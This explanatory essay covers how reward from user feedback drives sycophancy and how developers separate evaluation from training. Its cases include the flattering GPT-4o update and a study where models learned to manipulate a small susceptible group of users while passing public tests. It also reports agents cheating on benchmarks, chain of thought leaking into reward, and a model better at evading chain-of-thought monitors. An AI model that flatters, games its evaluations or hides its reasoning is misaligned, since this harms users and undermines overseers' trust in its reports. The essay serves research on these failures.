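Meta used a single signal in all these roles. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were most strongly correlated with users returning in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and 10 points is a very large difference when users give hearts to about 0.1% of answers.

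The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart. The team then used the model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in past A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This test has the same limit as Arena's test of AutoEval, because nobody had trained the ten versions directly to earn hearts.

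The researchers next trained three policies that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. In an A/B test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% over a policy with no weight on hearts, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the larger gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The answers also became noticeably more cheerful. The researchers write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their results.

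Optimizing too strongly for heart reactions also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so an affectionate goodbye can get one without making the answer more useful. The extra hearts would count as an improvement in an A/B test that used them as its measure.

### What silence means

Han and colleagues labelled every answer without a heart as a negative example, although many satisfied users must have left no reaction. Hearts were also especially common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the chatbot. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. The researchers tried to filter out such cases, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against valid refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

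Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for signals such as copying, which users give without being asked for a rating. They assume that

copied = liked × acted

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act.

For example, suppose users like 60% of both factual answers and casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the casual replies they like. Users then copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all casual replies. A reward model trained to treat uncopied responses as disliked will learn that factual answers are ten times as likely to please.

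The method estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user likes it and that the user is inclined to act. It uses them to calculate the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer. In the example, this is 59% for the casual replies and 43% for the factual answers. The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of treating every uncopied answer as disliked. The method then updates its estimates and repeats.

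Wang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct. They also assume that a copy always means the user liked the answer, and that liking and acting are independent once the prompt and answer are known. The probabilities are hard to estimate correctly because a copy rate of 3% could mean that users like 60% of the answers and act on 5% of those, or that they like 5% and act on 60%. The two estimates are interchangeable in the method's formulas, so a developer can't tell from the copying records alone which explanation is right. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer would give better evidence.

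The researchers tested the method on three public datasets, hiding some of the known ratings to imitate users who leave none. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

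The gains carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy gave safe answers to 93% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The figure was 84% when the reward model treated a missing rating as a dislike, and 91% with the best competing method. An LLM judge decided which answers were safe.

These are clear improvements over the simplest approach and smaller ones over the alternatives. But the tests used simulated users, whose chance of acting depended on whether an answer was good, not on its topic. The tests therefore did not reproduce the difference between factual and casual answers that makes correction necessary.

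Even a perfect correction would only recover what users like at the time. If they like flattery, the corrected reward will reflect that preference more accurately and so favour flattery. The reward also can't account for regrets users have a month later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of this problem. The company released it on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

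OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, dated May 2, it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

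A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points, but with 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the starting model writes both equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy flatters less than 0.1% of the time with the first weights and 88% of the time with the second.

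These numbers are invented. In its two explanations, OpenAI does not give the real weights or compare the update with a model trained without the new reward, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed remains uncertain.

The table shows what OpenAI has said about its checks before the release.

| Check | Did it depend on users' approval? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test sets | Not directly | Results looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
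| Safety tests | No | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Yes | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | No | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |

The A/B test used the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs ratings, so its good result did little to confirm that the reward was working properly. The automatic tests depended less on users' approval, but none of them checked for the fault. Only the expert testers both judged the model separately from users and noticed that something was wrong.

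OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

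### What others reported and inferred

The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version daily. The rate of return had become an important measure at the company. After the full release, many of the most vocal users complained about the flattery, so users could recognise the fault even though the A/B test had not revealed it.

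OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees described a more specific warning to the *Times*, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the new version had felt off.

Withdrawing the update did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. Comparing the update with the version it replaced could therefore have missed sycophancy that both shared.

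Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and concludes that the system learned to favor answers that immediately pleased the customer. This is a reasonable inference from OpenAI's statements, but nobody outside the company could test it by retraining the model with different rewards.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. These changes can provide evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval. Its plans for an optional early test with volunteers and a greater emphasis on long-term satisfaction still depend on that approval. Users who have had more time may notice faults they missed in a quick rating, but they can also stay satisfied with a model that misleads them.

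### When only a few users are harmed

Average ratings can hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, then repeated the process.

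The experiment covered four situations, including conversations about personal problems and requests to book travel. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that could reward harmful answers. Harmful behaviour became much more common in all four situations, usually within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from information in the conversation and behaved harmfully towards them, while still treating the other users appropriately.

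This could look like progress in a release trial. Suppose 200 of a trial's 10,000 users are susceptible. If the new model raises approval among those 200 from 50% to 90% and leaves everyone else's unchanged, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues also ran public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often changed little or not at all, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the starting model's. General test questions lack the personal details that triggered the harmful behaviour, so adding more such questions would not necessarily reveal it.

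Continued safety training made the public tests even less informative. It did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, but it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations, but in others the model learned subtler harmful behaviour that was harder for the judge to detect.

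The study shows that a model can get good average ratings and good scores on public tests while seriously harming a minority of users. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They did not train on real users because of the cost and possible ethical problems.

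Even a very small share of users matters for a product as large as ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably affect its average results. Among 800 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 560,000 people. The rate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

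Measuring continued use instead of ratings wouldn't solve this. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They may have used it more because they were already struggling. Either way, a developer that measured success by frequent use would count them among its most satisfied users.

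### Sycophancy tests in later releases

According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers to conversations like those in ChatGPT for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward to train the model to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

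These tests directly measured the fault that OpenAI had missed in April. The second result also comes from a better use of A/B testing, because the test measured what the model wrote instead of whether people liked it. But the system card doesn't say whether the tests used a different grader from the training reward, so the tests and the reward may share errors.

OpenAI later added tests of emotional reliance and mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations.

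OpenAI still had reasons to pursue users' approval. GPT-5 uses a router to choose between a faster and a slower model, and OpenAI trains the router partly on users' preferences and on when they switch models. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

The next month, xAI published results from a user trial and a sycophancy test of Grok 4.1. From November 1 to 14, the company gave early versions to a growing share of users without announcing it. xAI reports that users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous production model in 64.78% of blind comparisons.

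The sycophancy test measured how often the model accepted a wrong answer suggested by the user. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 7% for Grok 4, 19% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, and 23% for the version that doesn't. xAI released both versions of Grok 4.1. It had trained the model to be less sycophantic and says this worked, but both rates are well above Grok 4's.

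A developer who looked only at the user trial would have seen a clear improvement and missed that Grok agreed with wrong answers more often. These results don't show that training on user ratings made Grok more sycophantic, because xAI has not isolated the effect of any one reward. The user trial and the sycophancy test may also have compared Grok with different earlier models.

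## Ways to keep evaluation separate from training

The sycophancy test revealed a fault in Grok 4.1 that the user trial missed, because the test measured something other than users' approval. Developers can plan for such differences by keeping part of the evaluation out of training. The table lists five things they can change between training and testing.

| What differs between training and testing | Leak it stops | What it misses |
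|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Scores that rise because the model has seen the questions | Habits that win on any prompt, such as padding |
| Annotators | Overfitting to the quirks of individual people | Mistakes that most people make under the same conditions |
| Judge | Flaws peculiar to the judge used in training | Flaws common to many language models |
| Criterion | Omissions in the training rubric or reward | Faults that neither criterion covers |
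| Decision-maker | Scores that rise because the training team keeps choosing by them | Errors in the test itself |

Replacing only one of the components that evaluation shares with training leaves the others shared. A developer who writes new evaluation prompts but keeps the judge used in training will still reward whatever that judge overrates.

### Prompts

Developers usually start by deleting training examples that share text with the test. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give an exact rule in *Tülu 3*, which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for sequences of eight tokens that a test prompt shared with a training example. They counted a prompt as overlapping if the sequences it shared with a single example covered more than half of the prompt. They considered a training dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts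 in any test.

The team dropped every training dataset that was contaminated with the tests it was saving for the final evaluation. When a dataset overlapped with the tests used during development, the team sometimes deleted only the matching examples, because dropping the whole dataset would have made the model worse.

A search for shared text can't find the same question in different words. "How should I answer my professor's email about a late assignment?" and "What do I write back to a lecturer who wants my overdue essay?" share no eight-word sequence, but the same answer would suit both.

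Another way to hold out prompts is to delay their release. The data vendor Scale AI runs a public preference leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. Scale promises not to share any data that resembles the live leaderboard's until that data is more than 60 days old. Gu (2025) writes in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that developers therefore can't simply tune their models to the rankings.

This claim goes too far, because a developer with three-month-old Showdown data could probably still learn much of what today's voters like. The embargo does keep developers from training on the newest prompts, which is useful because users resubmit some prompts, as they do on Arena. But people's tastes probably change more slowly than their prompts, which would explain why Arena's AutoEval could predict new rankings from old votes.

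### Annotators

Testing a model with people who supplied none of its training data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, protects mainly against the quirks of individual annotators. This protection is limited in Showdown, whose voters come from Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires people to produce training data. A developer that buys preference data from Scale may therefore train on judgements from the same pool of workers that ranks its models. Gu doesn't say whether any individuals do both.

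Showdown's contributors use its app for their own everyday tasks and can skip any vote, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's prompts. Scale also verifies each contributor's country, age, language, education and profession, so a developer could check whether a result holds for people unlike its own annotators.

Developers can also give the test annotators something the training annotators lacked, such as time, expertise or a search engine. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, only the answers of people without a time limit showed that the model had barely improved.

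### Judges

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta used a second reward model to check the first. It compared candidate policies by their scores from its latest reward model, but training had already pushed the policies to raise those scores. To detect any drift from human preferences, Meta also scored the policies with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets. It reported no such drift and suggested that retraining the main reward model between rounds had helped to prevent it.

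The check took little effort and could reveal faults that came from Meta's own annotators or instructions. But the two reward models weren't fully separate, because Meta had also used public preference data to train the main one. If the public data favoured long answers, both scores could have risen just because answers got longer. So agreement between the two models was only weak reassurance, though a disagreement would have been a clear warning.

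Developers can now use a language model from another company as the second judge. This avoids the closest relationships that cause preference leakage. Avoiding them matters because most of the remedies that Li and colleagues tried on a related judge failed. But using another company's model doesn't make the judges' errors independent. Zhou found that a policy trained on one company's judge also misled judges from two other companies.

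Developers need to know which models shaped the training data to choose a judge unrelated to those models. Gehrmann notes that people often use evaluation metrics to generate training data for reward models and pay little attention to which ones they use. A judge may therefore have labelled the reward model's data before it grades the policy.

According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI published guidelines on September 29, 2026 recommending that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of data, so that they can undo the damage it has caused. Developers could also use these records to check whether a judge is related to the reward.

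Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, combined a different judge with a check against people. They trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom were inclined to approve of harmful or flattering answers. The reward was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. GPT-4.1 mini then rated how harmful the answers were, so the evaluation used a different judge and a different criterion from training.

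To check the second judge, the three researchers rated 150 answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the judge had scored it. They compared each researcher's scores with the average of the other two, then did the same with the judge's scores. The judge agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with one another, reaching 0.786 compared with their 0.807 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

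The judge was also more lenient than the researchers in two of the three situations. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use it to follow changes during training and warn against reading its scores as a measure of how safe the answers are. The sample they used to check the judge included answers from all 11 models in the experiment, which avoids the problem Dietz described of checking a judge on old systems and then trusting it on new ones.

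But the raters had designed the experiment and used the same definitions of harm they had given the judge. Their ratings show that the judge applied those definitions much as they would, but not whether other people would accept them. A sample of 150 can also miss rare failures. If the judge were wrong about 1% of answers, a random sample of 150 would contain none of them 22% of the time.

### Criteria

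A developer can check some answers without asking anyone for a preference, such as whether a program passes its tests or a date is right. The evaluation still has to check more than the reward did. If Wen and colleagues had evaluated programs with the same two simple tests that supplied the reward, they would have recorded only an improvement.

Developers can also use later results in place of immediate judgements. For example, they could ask the student a week later whether the professor accepted the new deadline, or ask users after a month whether they regret following some advice. These results arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the answer. They can also favour the wrong behaviour, since an invented family emergency might well get the student an extension.

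A benchmark can be separate from training and still fail to detect the fault that training causes. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their models' scores on seven public safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour that the same models learned during training. One benchmark measured sycophancy, with higher scores for safer models. When users asked a general chatbot for advice, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of −0.87 with the harmful behaviour, so models with higher scores tended to learn less of it. When the chatbot played a life coach, the correlation was +0.31, which could be due to chance. The benchmark would therefore have been of little use to the developer of the life coach.

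For some work, nobody has a reliable way to check the outcome. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that research how to make other AI systems safe. Parts of this research are vague tasks whose results are hard for people to judge, and the paper warns that the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. New prompts and new judges don't solve this problem if no available judge can recognise the error. A developer can still limit its claims, for example by reporting that people preferred the new answers without concluding that the answers were better.

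### Decisions

A test leaks a little information each time someone uses it to make a choice, even if its prompts never enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes one after another. None of them makes the model better in general, but each shifts the score on the test prompts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer keeps a change only when the score rises, the average gain per change tried is 0.4 points. After 20 changes, the test score has risen by about 8 points, while the score on new prompts has not changed. A developer that tests many variants on Arena and publishes the best score gets a similar false gain in one step.

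The Tülu 3 team divided its tests into a development set and an unseen set. It chose its data, methods and settings using scores on the development set, and did not look at scores on the unseen set while making those choices. The unseen tests covered the same skills with different questions. For example, the development set tested mathematics with the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and the unseen set tested it with DeepMind Mathematics.

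The Tülu 3 team found that its choices broadly carried over to the unseen tests, but scores for following precise instructions dropped sharply. The development test for this skill, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as writing an answer without commas. The Tülu 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored a little over 80% on IFEval, but less than half that on an unseen test with new kinds of instructions.

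The training method helps to explain the gap, because part of the reward came from programs that checked the kinds of instructions used in IFEval. The prompts were different, so a search for copied questions would have found none, but the models had been trained on the same types of instruction that the development test measured. Other developers' models also did much worse on the new instructions, so these may be harder, or those developers may have trained for IFEval too.

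An unseen test works fully only once. If the team had looked at the poor result, changed its training and tested again, the test would have become part of development. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to use a test more often in *The reusable holdout*. Their method lets a program answer questions about the held-out data without showing the data to anyone. Applied to language models, it works as follows:

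1. The developer draws two large sets of prompts at random from the same source. The team can use the development set freely, but only the program can see the holdout set.
2. For each candidate model, the program calculates the score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the development score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with a little noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
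5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the developer has to collect a new holdout set.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A candidate scores 72% on the development set and 71% on the holdout set, so the program returns 72%. The team learns that the development score is roughly right, but almost nothing else about the holdout set. Another candidate scores 80% on the development set and 71% on the holdout set. The program now returns something like 71.4%, so the team learns that most of the apparent gain was false. Because the program reveals so little when the scores agree, the team can test a very large number of candidates before it overfits to the holdout set.

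Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with 10,000 features, all unrelated to the labels. They used 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000. An analyst who used both sets to pick 500 promising features got a classifier with about 63% accuracy on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could use the held-out examples only through the program, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

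Preference tests are often too small for this method. With 500 prompts in each set and a win rate near 50%, the two scores differ by more than 4 points about a fifth of the time by chance, and each such difference uses up part of the budget. With 10,000 prompts in each set, chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

The method also protects only against overfitting to a particular sample of prompts. It does not catch errors that the reward and the evaluation share. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to answers with broken web addresses, a policy that invents addresses will score equally well on both sets, and the program will confirm the inflated score.

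A developer can also separate the people who train a model from those who decide whether to continue. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. The September 2026 guidelines recommend that several senior managers review a written safety case before a major reinforcement-learning run. IT之家 reports that the reviewers would include the heads of safety and research and the chief scientist, and that each should be able to veto the run. A veto lets one reviewer stop a run even when the test scores support continuing, but the reviewers all work for the company, which has an interest in producing the model.

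### How Anthropic tested its automated researchers

An experiment at Anthropic shows how to use different tests for training, selection and final evaluation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as sycophancy and deception. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. They handled ten faults, one at a time, and could repeatedly try new methods and see their scores for up to 48 hours.

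For each fault, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five public benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but did not see the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on the benchmarks, found by multiplying the shares and taking the root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on only some of the benchmarks. In a separate trial that targeted a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

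For each fault, the researchers kept another benchmark that the agents did not know about and could not reach. For all ten faults, the method that led on the public benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then ran further tests on the leading method that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that this choice turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set.

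The final test was Petri, a tool in which language models hold longer conversations with the tested model and try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither the agents nor the researchers had used Petri's results to choose the training methods. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

This is better evidence than the chosen methods' scores on the hidden benchmark would have been, because nobody had selected the methods for doing well on Petri. The researchers also ran two searches that accepted only novel methods, one for sycophancy and one for power seeking, and the results show why the last step was useful. These methods did at least as well as the others on the public benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

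The agents also tried to get around the separation. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. One lucky repeat reached the top three for its fault, but none of the methods that the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating, so it might have overlooked tricks that it considered acceptable.

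In the paper's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to raise the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is the highest of many scores on the test the search was optimizing for, so it is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

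### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

Developers can also reserve part of the model's output for evaluation, such as the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Suppose a policy writes that the user is wrong but will give a higher rating for agreement, and then agrees. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see the fault. If the training grader also reads it and subtracts points, the policy may stop agreeing, or it may keep agreeing but stop writing down why, which removes the evidence of the fault.

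OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Training then doesn't directly shape the reasoning, so it remains available as evidence. This is a recommendation, so OpenAI may not have trained every model this way.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping evaluation separate from training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents. In the most recent one, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. The reports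 don't establish how much the models' reasoning changed as a result. A developer who relies on this separation needs to test regularly that it is working.

Even if the grader never sees the reasoning, the reasoning may not stay informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, though the finding doesn't show why.

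Evaluation results can also influence training through developers' decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks warnings of misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. If the warnings come from reading the chain of thought, each decision favours runs whose reasoning looks harmless. However, a few decisions per run exert far less selection pressure than a reward for every answer, and ignoring the warnings would be worse.

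### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can use its own prompts, judges and criteria, and takes no part in training decisions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. The table combines the descriptions in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

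| Organisation | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
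| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but the agreements give them much less. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo, one of the evaluators, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments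 exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the main objection follows from the published terms. A company that chooses which models, documents and staff an evaluator sees can steer the evaluator away from a problem without editing the conclusions. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

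Access matters especially for errors that the reward and the evaluation share, because someone has to see both to notice them. Transluce's work comes closest to this. It will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and a second assessment planned for 2027 would cover how test results influence release decisions. However, OpenAI's description of the first assessment lists models, tests, results and documents, but doesn't mention reward models or training data. Without these, Transluce could find a gap in the tests but would struggle to show that a test and a reward rely on the same faulty judge.

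An evaluator's findings also can't serve as a separate test once the developer trains on them. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs, which may well improve the models. Its measurements will then be part of development, so someone else will have to evaluate the resulting models.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An outside team that relies on language models can bring back the errors that a human check was supposed to catch.

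### Training on a known fault

Expert judgements are the most expensive part of keeping evaluation strictly separate from training. Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons that three experts each judge for ten minutes would cost $75,000. The developer also can't train on these judgements, even though the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment found that judgements from annotators who can check the facts are the most useful for training.

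A stronger objection to keeping evaluation separate from training is that it can leave known faults unfixed. If a test shows that a model flatters users, a developer who refuses to train on that finding keeps the test clean but releases a model that flatters users, which few people would defend. But a developer who trains on the test's own prompts and grader can no longer tell whether the fault has gone or only moved to situations the test doesn't cover.

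The usual compromise is to train on the known fault and evaluate with a newly built measure of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did part of this that year. After a model for long tasks made mistakes during internal use that the existing tests had not captured, the company paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and then restored limited access. If the new tests guided the training, they would be development tests, and a final check would need other examples of the same failures.

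The compromise works best if different people build the new measure, and do so before training starts. For flattery, the training data might contain users who state false facts, while the new test contains users who ask for an opinion on their own poems. The new test would also use a different judge and some human ratings. If flattery falls in both, the model has probably learned something general. The old test can still show whether the fault returns.

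According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness, to test how far the effects carry over. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on health questions alone also improved scores on tests unrelated to health, and training without any health or science data improved scores on the health tests, so the model probably hadn't learned only the training topics. The number of improved benchmarks doesn't show how large the gains were, and the same company chose both the traits and the tests.

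New measures also become less reliable over time. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that newer models can recognise test environments that seemed realistic to earlier ones, and may then behave differently. Whether they will behave better or worse is hard to predict. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the old tests remained somewhat useful for comparing models. To know how often a fault occurs in real use, a developer has to keep checking the test against real use and build a new one when the two diverge.
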